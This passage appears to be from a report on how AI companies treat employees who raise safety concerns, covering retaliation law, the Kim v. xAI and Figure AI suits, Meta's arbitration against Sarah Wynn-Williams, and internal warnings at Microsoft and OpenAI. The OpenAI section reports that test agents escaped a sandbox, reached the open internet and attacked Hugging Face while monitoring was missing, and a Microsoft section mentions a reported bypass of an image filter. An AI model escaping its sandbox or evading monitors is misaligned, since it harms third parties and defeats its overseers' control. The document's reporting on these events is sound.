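5. **Who decided?** As in a leak inquiry, the decision-maker should have no stake in the dispute. The author of the explanation matters as well. After the 2019 dismissals, a blog post under the name of Google's legal chief, Kent Walker, told staff why the company had put employees on leave. When the workers' lawyer wanted to question him about it, Walker swore that others had written the post and he had only approved it, according to Fortune (2021).

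The third question is usually the most useful and the hardest for outsiders to answer, because the company holds the disciplinary records.

| Case | Timing | Rule existed and was known | Treatment of others | Reason written and unchanged | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | One day after her two emails | Two-week review rule existed, but Dean called the sensitive-topics review confusing; no known rule against the email | Researchers could usually resolve managers' objections to a paper; not known for the email | Written, but Google relied on both a resignation and her conduct | Kacholia sent the email; Gebru blamed Dean |
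| Mitchell | Suspended seven weeks after Gebru left, dismissed a month later | Security policies existed; how they applied to her own notes is not known | Not known | Public reason broadly the same, with more violations later; written notice not known | Not known |
| Lemoine | Leave while he was raising concerns, dismissal in July | Google says the policies were clear | Not known | Public reason the same throughout; written notice not known | Not known |
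| Beiermeister | After her objections; the interval is not known | Not known, because the alleged act is not public | Not known | OpenAI told her the reason; whether in writing is not known | Not known |
| Nimbus | Within weeks of the sit-ins | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Gebru's case is the hardest for the company to defend. Kacholia both gave the order that Gebru resisted and ended her employment. Google's objections to the paper were also ordinary. Simonite notes that complaints about missing citations normally lead to revisions, and that reviewers for an academic conference accepted the paper. In Google's favour, Gebru was a manager who had urged many colleagues to stop work on a company programme, and some employers would discipline a manager for that whatever the subject.

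Google has a better case against Lemoine, since he published material from an unreleased product and the company's reason did not change. Mitchell's case depends on what was in the files. If the system treats all staff alike, the automatic lockout suggests that nobody singled her out on the first day, but people decided what to do about her a month later.

The record on Beiermeister contains too little information to support a conclusion either way. For Nimbus, the test has to be applied to each employee separately, and the public facts are not detailed enough to do that.

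Because personnel records are private, an entry of "not known" should not by itself count against the company, but it should not count in the company's favour either. A company that wants to be believed can often fill some of these gaps without naming anyone, for example by publishing how many employees it found to have broken a rule and how many of them it dismissed.

### Leave, loss of access and reassignment

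A company that suspects a breach can protect its secrets with measures short of dismissal while it investigates. It can reverse those measures if its suspicion proves wrong.

**Paid leave** keeps an employee away from sensitive systems without costing them their income. Lemoine was on leave for more than six weeks before Google dismissed him. Leave works best when the company says at the start what it is investigating and when it expects to finish. A long, unexplained absence can discourage colleagues from speaking up almost as much as a dismissal would.

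**Loss of access** can be limited to what the company is worried about, such as model weights, so that the employee can carry on with other work. Google cut Mitchell off from its whole network. Gebru wrote at the time that the company had told Mitchell to expect "at least a few days", but Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* notes that Mitchell's accounts stayed suspended for weeks. The company should let a locked-out employee, or their lawyer, ask for particular messages that might support the employee's version of events.

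**Reassignment** makes sense when an employee can no longer be trusted with one kind of information but does good work otherwise. It can also be a disguised punishment. Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton helped organise the 2018 walkout at Google. In a letter reported by Fortune (2019), Whittaker wrote that Google had told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at an outside institute she had co-founded. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her.

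These were the employees' allegations, but they can be tested with the same five questions as a dismissal. Moving a safety researcher to a product with no safety problems takes them away from the work they criticized. A company with a real security reason for a move should be able to name the information it is protecting and offer a role of similar pay and standing.

A written warning is often the fairest response to a first breach that did little harm. The employee learns exactly what the rule is, and if they break it again, the company can show that they knew about it.

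### When dismissal is defensible

An employee can be sincere about a danger and still commit a breach serious enough to justify dismissal. For example, someone who posts a dangerous model's weights online to prove that it is dangerous makes it available to everyone, including people who might misuse it. An employer could not reasonably keep that person in a job with access to the next model.

Most breaches are less clear. Dismissal for one is easier to defend when:

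- the information was secret and its release could do real harm, to the public or to the company's legitimate business;
- the employee knew the rule, or had received a warning;
- the employee disclosed much more than the concern required;
- a safer route was open, and someone with authority had given the concern a serious answer;
- the company would have dismissed an employee with no concern for the same act.

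The last condition is essential, because without it the breach is a pretext for the dismissal. The others affect how serious the breach was. For example, an employee who showed a reporter one page of test results after managers had ignored a warning for months has a much better excuse than one who never tried an internal channel. The law may still allow the company to dismiss either employee.

By Google's account, Lemoine's case meets several of these conditions, since the company had discussed his claim with him for months and he kept releasing information about the product. The harm from the release was less obvious, because Google had published a research paper on LaMDA in January 2022, and a transcript of how a chatbot talks is far less useful to a competitor than code or weights. A reasonable manager could have dismissed him for repeatedly defying a rule, but dismissing him for giving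 away a valuable secret would be harder to justify.

The manager has to judge the disclosure by what the employee knew at the time and how much of the secret they needed to reveal. Whether Lemoine was right about sentience should not decide whether his dismissal was justified. If being wrong were enough to justify dismissal, only employees who were already certain would report anything. But employees also shouldn't be able to publish any secret and hope that later events prove the danger real, which they could do if being right excused every breach.

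## Retaliation lawsuits, arbitration and remedies

An employee who thinks a company dismissed them for reporting a danger can ask a court or an arbitrator to decide. The statutes differ in detail, but a retaliation claim usually goes through five steps:

1. **Protected disclosure.** The employee made a report that the law protects, to someone the law lists as a recipient.
2. **Knowledge.** A person who influenced the decision knew about the report or suspected it.
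3. **Adverse action.** The company dismissed or demoted the employee, or harmed them in some other serious way.
4. **Causal link.** The report contributed to that action.
5. **Employer's defence.** The company shows that it would have done the same if the employee had reported nothing.

An employee who disclosed concerns only in a newspaper interview will usually fail at the first step. For employees who pass it, the result often depends on who must prove the last two steps and how strong the proof must be.

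### Who has to prove what

Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code divides the burden of proof for section 1102.5 claims the same way SB 53 does for covered employees. The employee must show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, which means showing that this is highly probable.

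In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that employees suing under section 1102.5 do not have to prove that the company's lawful explanation was a pretext in order to win. Some courts had previously imposed that heavier burden. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong tint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance.

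Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who reported a misleading safety claim and also missed three deadlines. Under the old approach, the company could win if the engineer failed to show that the deadlines were just an excuse. Under section 1102.6, the company can lose even if the deadlines were a real reason, because it has to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer over them alone. That is difficult if it kept others who missed as many.

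Since January 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has provided for a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of protected activity. The employee does not have to prove the causal link at the outset, but the company can rebut the presumption.

Federal law has moved in a similar direction. Trevor Murray, who wrote research for investors at the bank UBS, said that two leaders of a trading desk had pressed him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in 2012 after he complained to his supervisor. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not have to prove that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent", only that the report contributed to the decision. Such cases can take many years. Murray's was still unresolved in 2025, when an appeals court ordered a new trial because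 it found fault with the judge's instructions to the jury.

An employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5 but only 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the US Department of Labor. Someone who waits a year hoping for a settlement may therefore lose the Sarbanes-Oxley claim while still being able to sue under section 1102.5.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. His law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his allegations in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on any of them.

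Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He says he began pressing for more work on safety that December, after the company released an image generator. In January 2025 he warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could give people usable instructions for bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He raised these concerns with his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba; the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks; and a research team leader.

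Kim was also studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent xAI's legal department a written report on discrimination in the model, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he updated Musk in person.

He planned to present his findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, he says, Ba took him to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim brought Hendrycks into the meeting by phone, and Hendrycks objected. Hendrycks later told him that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal in another argument that night.

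Kim raised all of these concerns inside the company. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* quotes the opening of his October 2025 X post, in which he praised the systems his team had built and did not complain about safety. His concerns became public through the lawsuit, almost nine months after he lost his job. His claim therefore doesn't depend on any protection for talking to the press, and xAI can't say that it dismissed him for a public disclosure.

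The table applies the five steps. The right-hand column contains arguments open to the defendants, which they may or may not make.

| Step | What Kim alleges | What xAI could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | He reported that Grok discriminated by race and could help people make illegal weapons | He described dangers and flaws, and no law forbade them |
| Knowledge | He complained to Ba directly, and Ba had his August report | Little, if the emails exist |
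| Adverse action | Ba dismissed him | Nothing |
| Causal link | Ba called AI safety "useless" and acted days before the presentation | Kim had complained for nine months, and xAI had let him move to the safety team |
| Employer's defence | Ba gave several reasons and withdrew some of them | The project or his work was poor, and it would have dismissed him anyway |

#### Which laws Kim says xAI broke

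The first step looks like the hardest for Kim. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, so his lawyers have to connect his warnings to particular laws. They name four main ones, some of which fit his warnings better than others.

Federal law bans distributing information about explosives or weapons of mass destruction to someone who intends to use it for violence. The ban applies only if the distributor knows of that intent. A company whose chatbot answers millions of users will seldom know what any one of them is planning, though it might if the user said so in the conversation.

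Kim's lawyers also cite section 11549.63 of California's Government Code, quoting its statement that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. The passage reads as a general policy, not a rule that a company could break. It may better support Kim's separate claim that he was dismissed in violation of public policy, because that claim requires a policy with a basis in law.

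Kim also relies on California's consumer protection and unfair competition laws. He says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. This is the most conventional of his theories, because laws against deceiving customers clearly apply to AI companies. Its weakness is that the warnings he describes in detail were about weapons and bias, so xAI may argue that his lawyers thought of consumer deception afterwards. The written report of August 2025 could settle that, depending on what it says about xAI's public claims.

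SB 53 would have fit his warnings about biological weapons much better, but it took effect more than three months after his dismissal. He would probably have been a covered employee under the law once he joined the safety team.

#### Cause and defence

Kim's case is stronger on causation. His August report and his meeting with Musk both fell within 90 days of the dismissal, and he has sued under section 98.6 as well as section 1102.5, so he can invoke the presumption. If Hendrycks testifies that Ba kept changing his explanation for the dismissal, xAI will struggle to prove that any one of the reasons Ba gave would have led to it on its own.

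Kim says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. This account helps explain why xAI would dismiss someone for raising AI safety when its owner had warned about AI for years. It also lets xAI argue that its leadership welcomed the reports and that Ba had some other objection to Kim. That argument would not protect the company if Ba's motive was retaliation, because Ba had the power to dismiss Kim and did so.

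Kim's lawyers add that he was proved right when Grok later produced sexual images of real people without their consent. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a "global uproar" over the images. The episode supports his general complaint that Grok lacked safeguards, but it has less to do with the warnings that he says got him fired.

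According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately commented. The suit came three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, so the companies were likely to stay silent whatever the merits of the case. There is no known coverage of any answer they have since filed in court.

BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* suggests that a win for Kim could reinforce protection for employees who complain internally. Section 1102.5 already explicitly covers such complaints. A ruling would be more useful if it addressed whether an engineer can reasonably believe that a company breaks the law by releasing a model that might help with a weapon.

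### Robert Gruendel's suit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot start-up Figure AI, sued in federal court in California in 2025. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*, Gruendel alleges that he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that one had already malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

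He also says that Figure showed two prospective investors a safety plan he had prepared, and that it "gutted" the plan in the month it closed a large investment round. Figure dismissed him in September 2025. Like Kim, he had complained internally.

Gruendel may find it easier than Kim to connect his warnings with existing law, because a judge could consider them without taking a view on the risks of advanced AI. A robot that can injure the engineers working beside it is an ordinary workplace hazard, and California law protects employees who complain about such hazards. As Gruendel suggests, showing investors a safety plan and then abandoning it could be fraud if the company misled them about its intentions.

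Gruendel says Figure attributed his dismissal to a "vague" change in business direction, but the company has said publicly that he performed poorly and that his allegations are false. If Gruendel can prove what the company told him at the time, Figure's lawyers will have to explain why the reason changed. Performance reviews from before his warnings would be the best evidence for Figure.

Thubron mentions no counterclaim, but he was writing when the case was new. Companies in Figure's position sometimes file one, typically because the employee kept confidential documents. A company that discovers during the lawsuit that the employee had copied files can also use this as a defence. If it proves that it would have dismissed anyone for copying them, a court can limit what the employee recovers, often by stopping back pay at the date of the discovery. This is one reason for employees to ask a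 lawyer before collecting evidence as they leave.

### When the company sues

A company that believes an employee has revealed its secrets can sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement, misuse of trade secrets, or both. The contract claim is simpler, because the company only has to show that the agreement covered the information and that the employee disclosed it. For the trade-secret claim, the company must also prove that the information was valuable because others did not know it, and that the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method would probably meet that test, but a manager's remark that safety tests take too long would not.

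Federal trade-secret law requires employers to mention the immunity for confidential reports in any contract they make with staff about confidential information. A company that leaves this out can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages or its legal fees from that employee under the federal statute.

The company often cares more about stopping further disclosure than about money. To stop it, the company needs an injunction, a court order that would forbid the employee to disclose more. When deciding whether to grant one before trial, a federal judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side an order would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. A company has a good chance of stopping someone from publishing model weights but a poor chance of stopping someone from calling its products dangerous, since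 US courts are very reluctant to ban speech before deciding whether it is unlawful.

California law also deters companies from suing employees over statements on public issues. The employee can ask the judge to dismiss the case early, and if the judge agrees, the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company can avoid many of these obstacles if the employee has agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. Meta used arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at the company, then called Facebook. Her memoir, *Careless People*, is only partly about AI. Her lawyers describe its main subjects as harassment at work, the company's conduct in China and Myanmar, and the harm its products do to young people. The case matters to AI employees because an AI company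 could use the same kind of contract and procedure.

Wynn-Williams left in 2017 under a severance agreement with non-disparagement and arbitration clauses. She says that Meta dismissed her for complaining of sexual harassment by executives, and that she signed because she needed health insurance for herself and two young children. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports Meta's reply that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payment.

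According to PPC Land's *Meta faces federal suit over $50,000-per-speech gag on its own whistleblower*, Meta began the arbitration on 7 March 2025, in the week the book was published, and applied for an emergency order to stop its release and distribution. Meta also named the publisher, Macmillan, and its imprint Flatiron, although neither had signed the severance agreement. Five days later, an emergency arbitrator issued an interim award that barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging Meta while the case continued.

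The book stayed on sale despite the order and became a number one bestseller. Wynn-Williams has borne most of the consequences. If each breach costs her $50,000, as PPC Land's headline implies, 16 breaches would cost her more than the payment she received in 2017.

#### Her attempt to get into court

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams asked a federal court in San Francisco to cancel the order and stop the arbitration. In Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), her lawyers say that Meta started the arbitration without her knowledge and won the order before anyone had found that she did anything wrong. They say that Meta later asked for further penalties over her appearance that spring at the Hay Festival in Britain, where she sat silent on a panel. They also accuse Meta of photographing her in public and demanding advance notice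 of her public appearances.

Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) outlines three main arguments:

- The order is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has judged it unlawful. The First Amendment does not bind Meta, but her lawyers argue that an arbitrator may not grant an order that no court could lawfully issue.
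- A federal law lets employees take sexual harassment disputes to court even if they had agreed beforehand to arbitrate. Her lawyers say the dispute over her speech is related to such a dispute.
- Meta promised in 2018 to stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, so it should not be able to rely on the clause now.

The obvious reply to the first argument is that people may sell their right to speak, and that Wynn-Williams did so for a large sum. The second argument is also uncertain, because Meta brought the case over what she said about the company, and she was not the one making a harassment claim.

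She lost on a different point. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 4 September a federal judge found she had given up her challenge in court by "thoroughly" taking part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing. The ruling leaves her subject to the order without establishing that the order was lawful.

Companies can lose their choice of forum in the same way. California Courts Newsroom's *9th Circuit says Roblox waived arbitration by litigating first* (2026) reports that the games company Roblox defended a case in federal court for nearly a year before invoking its arbitration agreement, and that a divided appeals court held it had waited too long. Because either side can harm its position by continuing in a forum it does not want, an employee who objects to an arbitration demand should get legal advice immediately, before filing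 a substantive response.

#### What arbitration changes for an employee's claim

If Kim had signed an arbitration clause covering disputes like his, xAI could ask the judge to send the case to an arbitrator, who would apply the same laws and burdens of proof. California courts require an arbitrator in such cases to be neutral, allow reasonable access to evidence, give a written decision and be able to award anything a court could.

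In arbitration, the employee would lose the right to a jury and most of the right to appeal. A court can set aside an arbitrator's decision for corruption or for exceeding the arbitrator's powers, but usually not for misreading the evidence or the law. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper than a trial, which is of some help to a person without a salary. Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt from clauses requiring arbitration, and S. 1792, the federal bill on AI whistleblowers, would also exempt claims brought under it.

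### What a successful claim is worth

Back pay is the money an employee would have earned between the dismissal and the judgment, minus what they earned elsewhere in that time. S. 1792 would double it. An invented example shows how much difference that would make. We assume that:

- The engineer earned $560,000 a year, half in salary and half in equity, which is close to the median that Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic.
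- The court decides the case two years after the dismissal, and the engineer wins.
- The engineer was out of work for the first six months.
- The value of the equity does not change.
- The court subtracts other earnings first and doubles the remainder.
- We ignore interest, tax and legal fees.

Over two years the engineer would have earned $1,120,000 at the old company. If they instead worked for 18 months at a non-profit on $200,000 a year, they earned $300,000, so back pay is $820,000 and the doubled amount is $1,640,000. The table also covers an engineer who joined a competitor on the same terms as before, and shows the amounts if the court refuses to count equity as pay.

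| New job after six months | Does the court count equity? | Ordinary back pay | Double back pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit, $200,000 salary | Yes | $820,000 | $1,640,000 |
| Non-profit, $200,000 salary | No | $260,000 | $520,000 |
| Competitor, same pay as before | Yes | $280,000 | $560,000 |
| Competitor, same pay as before | No | $140,000 | $280,000 |

The engineer at the non-profit would gain more if the court counted equity than if it doubled the back pay. Ordinary back pay with equity is $820,000, while double back pay without equity is $520,000. Lawyers for both sides will therefore argue over whether lost shares count, what they were worth and on what date to value them.

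The engineer who found an equally good job recovers much less, because most of the loss ended after six months. Many AI researchers can find new work quickly, so back pay will often be modest by industry standards and a small expense for their employers.

A California employee can claim more than back pay. Kim also wants compensation for future losses and emotional distress, and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Under section 1102.5, a court can make the company pay a winning employee's legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. An employee with a strong state claim might therefore already recover more than twice their back pay. The federal bill would matter most to people in states with weaker laws, and to those who reported a danger that broke no law.

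Kim has not stated how much he is seeking in damages. He became president of the Center for AI Safety shortly before he sued, and his pay there will reduce any award for lost earnings. But he also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That equity may be the largest part of his claim, since SpaceX has absorbed xAI and was about to hold what reporters expected to be the largest share sale in history. He has not specifically asked for his job back.

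### What becomes public

A lawsuit makes its allegations public the day it is filed. Before June 2026, few people outside xAI probably knew that Kim had accused Ba of saying "AI will kill us all anyway", or of misrepresenting a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that EU law required. Regulators can now read the second accusation and ask xAI about it. California law also shields statements in court papers from defamation claims, so employees can say more in a complaint than they safely could in an interview. They still have to keep trade secrets out of the complaint or file them under seal.

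The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Kim's lawyers could ask for Ba's messages about him, the results of Grok's safety tests, and records of how xAI treated other employees whose projects were not working out. Outsiders usually lack these facts when they try to judge a company's stated reason for a dismissal.

Judges commonly order both sides to keep sensitive documents from discovery confidential, so the public sees mainly what the lawyers attach to their motions or use at trial. The company can also request the employee's messages to friends, reporters and future employers, and its lawyers will look for any sign that the safety concern was an afterthought.

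Arbitration is much more private than a lawsuit, usually with no public file or open hearing. California requires arbitration providers to publish basic data on employment cases, such as the employer's name and the amount of any award, but the data don't show whether a model was dangerous. A company that wins can still publicise the result, as Wynn-Williams's lawyers say Meta did while the order prevented her from replying.

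Private claims sometimes become public through someone else's lawsuit. When xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, OpenAI (2025) alleged in its answer that a former finance employee had left xAI because he refused to take part in unlawful activity, and that he had recently filed an arbitration demand. OpenAI had an interest in embarrassing its opponent, and the arbitrator's view of the claim is not public.

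Most employment cases settle, and the company usually asks for confidentiality in return for payment. California restricts such terms in settlements of workplace harassment and discrimination claims, which can keep the amount confidential but not the facts. Those restrictions do not obviously cover a dispute over whether a chatbot is safe. If xAI settled with Kim, his complaint would stay on the public record, but he could lose the right to discuss it. The documents that might prove or disprove it would probably never become public.

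## Answering the concern and repairing internal channels

A court that hears a retaliation claim decides why the company acted against the employee. It usually doesn't decide whether the system was dangerous, so an employee can win damages while the system stays unchanged. The company has to answer the safety concern separately from the employee's claim, and a case at Microsoft shows how easily a company can deal with one and not the other.

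### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI products in his spare time. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He reported it internally in early December, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to take the post down immediately and would email him the reasons. He deleted the post but says he never received the email.

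At the end of January 2024, soon after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online, Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that they had investigated his technique and that it did not get past their filters. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board with a broader complaint, saying that ordinary prompts produced violent and sexualised images even without the technique. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to label it as unsuitable for children. CNBC published his account the same day. Within two days Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had cited, such as "pro choice" and "four twenty", though CNBC found that others still produced violent scenes.

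The companies' first answer may have been correct but still missed the problem. If the filters let harmful images through anyway, it hardly matters that nobody could bypass them. A company that checks only the exact claim in a report can close the case without fixing the underlying danger.

Microsoft treated Jones better than many companies treat employees in his position, since he was still working there when he wrote to the board. It did worse at fixing the fault, because about three months passed between his first report and the blocking of the prompts. Microsoft may already have been working on its filters, but the timing suggests that publicity sped up the work. Microsoft also asked Jones to delete his post. A company can reasonably ask an employee to remove a description of how to defeat a filter, but deleting the post would not have made the images any harder to make.

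In the opposite case, Google dismissed Blake Lemoine but says it put the chatbot he raised concerns about through 11 reviews. It therefore makes sense for different people to decide how to treat the employee and what to do about the system, so that the first decision neither delays nor replaces the second.

### Whether an employee must try inside first

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for justified whistleblowing in the early 1980s. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In his view an employee may go public when three conditions hold:

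1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior and explained the moral concern.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the other internal channels, going as far as the board if necessary.

For De George, going public becomes a duty, not just permissible, when two further conditions are met. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the change and is worth the personal risk. De George concluded that Ford's engineers had not been obliged to go public. The requirement for documented evidence is hard for staff at AI companies to meet, because their confidentiality agreements often forbid them to take away the documents that would prove their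 case.

Employees have good reasons to raise a concern internally first. Managers may know of a safeguard that the employee hasn't heard about, and they can change a model faster than any regulator. They can also do so without revealing the weakness to attackers.

The usual reply is that some hazards are too urgent to resolve internally first. If a company plans to release a dangerous model on Friday and has promised to answer concerns within 30 days, the employee cannot exhaust the internal channels before the harm begins. Jones faced a similar problem, since the public was already using the image generator when he first complained. On a strict reading of De George, he posted too early, about two weeks after his first report and well before he wrote to Microsoft's board.

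Speed and severity are different arguments, though. A catastrophe that might come in three years is severe, but it leaves the employee plenty of time to write to the board. Severity matters more when the harm is irreversible, because a company that answers the concern wrongly can't undo the result. It is also risky to let employees decide for themselves that a matter is too urgent for the usual procedure, since frightened people tend to reach that conclusion and may have seen only part of the evidence.

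A report to a state attorney general falls between the two positions. An employee can make one the same afternoon without revealing the weakness to the public, and California law protects many such reports. It is less clear whether an attorney general's office could stop a release by Friday.

### The bargain in the Right to Warn letter

De George's third condition gives a company an incentive to be slow, because an employee whose complaint is still under review has not yet exhausted internal channels. The 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* addresses this by making the company responsible for first creating an adequate internal process. Its signatories accepted that employees should use such a process before going public, but argued that they should remain free to tell the public until one exists.

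The letter asked for a process that let employees raise concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts, with anonymity they could verify. It also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, as long as they avoid revealing more than necessary. Sherry notes in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that the letter's request for a culture of open criticism made an exception for trade secrets.

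This request for voluntary promises leaves open who decides whether a process is inadequate or has failed. A company will tend to think its hotline is good enough. AIWI records that OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered the letter by pointing to an anonymous "Integrity Line", open around the clock since April 2024, and to a new Safety and Security Committee. These could satisfy the parts of the test about anonymity and perhaps the board. But a company hotline does not by itself bring a concern to a regulator or an outside expert. Google did not respond to reporters' questions about the letter.

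Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, told CNN that outsiders found it very hard to judge how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments. Another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already suggested directly to Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on safeguards, according to Sherry. Kokotajlo says Altman claimed to agree but very little changed.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

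The best-documented case of an unheeded warning became public in the autumn of 2026. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, describes how two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say no new security measures followed.

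The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the emails directly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, did not dispute the emails in his reported answer. He said the company took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

The executives' answer would have been a poor one even if nothing had gone wrong. As reported, they talked about the schedule and did not say that the monitoring was adequate or that the employees had misunderstood the tests. The warning itself may look good only in hindsight, since executives at a large AI company presumably receive many warnings and the public mostly hears about the ones that came true. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar emails came to nothing.

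There is also evidence that the employees had identified a real weakness. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, describe the company's own report on the attack. The models in the test had no system that automatically reviewed and blocked risky activity. By 26 May the models had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in late October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the attack. The replay somewhat overstates the monitors' performance, since their designers already knew what the attack looked like.

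Constantin also reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, raised the emails in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. That omission is hard to judge without knowing exactly what Casar had asked. But if a company leaves a known warning out of its account of an incident, legislators will probably suspect other omissions.

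#### Years of security complaints

Employees had also complained for years about how well OpenAI protected its own technology. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone who could read the code could see the workings of many projects unrelated to their own job. The newspaper also reports that researchers often modified the "sandboxes", the sealed environments in which they test new models, and that nobody regularly checked the changes for security holes. The complaint about sandboxes looks especially important now, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face began by escaping from one.

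OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate stores with strict controls, that the shared store does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one person familiar with the matter. The commitment was large, but it came the month after the Hugging Face attack and years after the first complaints. OpenAI also announced its "next internal security sprint" in a blog post after Reuters asked about the employees' concerns.

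OpenAI could also be defensive with outsiders who reported faults. When the security firm Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle, who found a flaw that exposed users' private chats, says his report to the official bug programme stalled until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company directly. They responded well, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. But if a reporting system works mainly for people with contacts, a junior employee with the same information is much less likely to get a problem fixed.

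California's attorney general has made the broader accusation in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The court has not yet tested that claim, and the two employees' emails would be obvious evidence for it.

### What the published policies promise

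A written policy sets out where employees can take a concern and what should happen next. AIWI found in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish it. Outsiders therefore had much less information about the policies at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, where staff have to rely on internal documents that nobody else can check.

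The companies' overall safety grades don't fill this gap. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. These grades cover everything from risk assessment to governance, so a company can improve its rank by testing its models better without improving its hotline.

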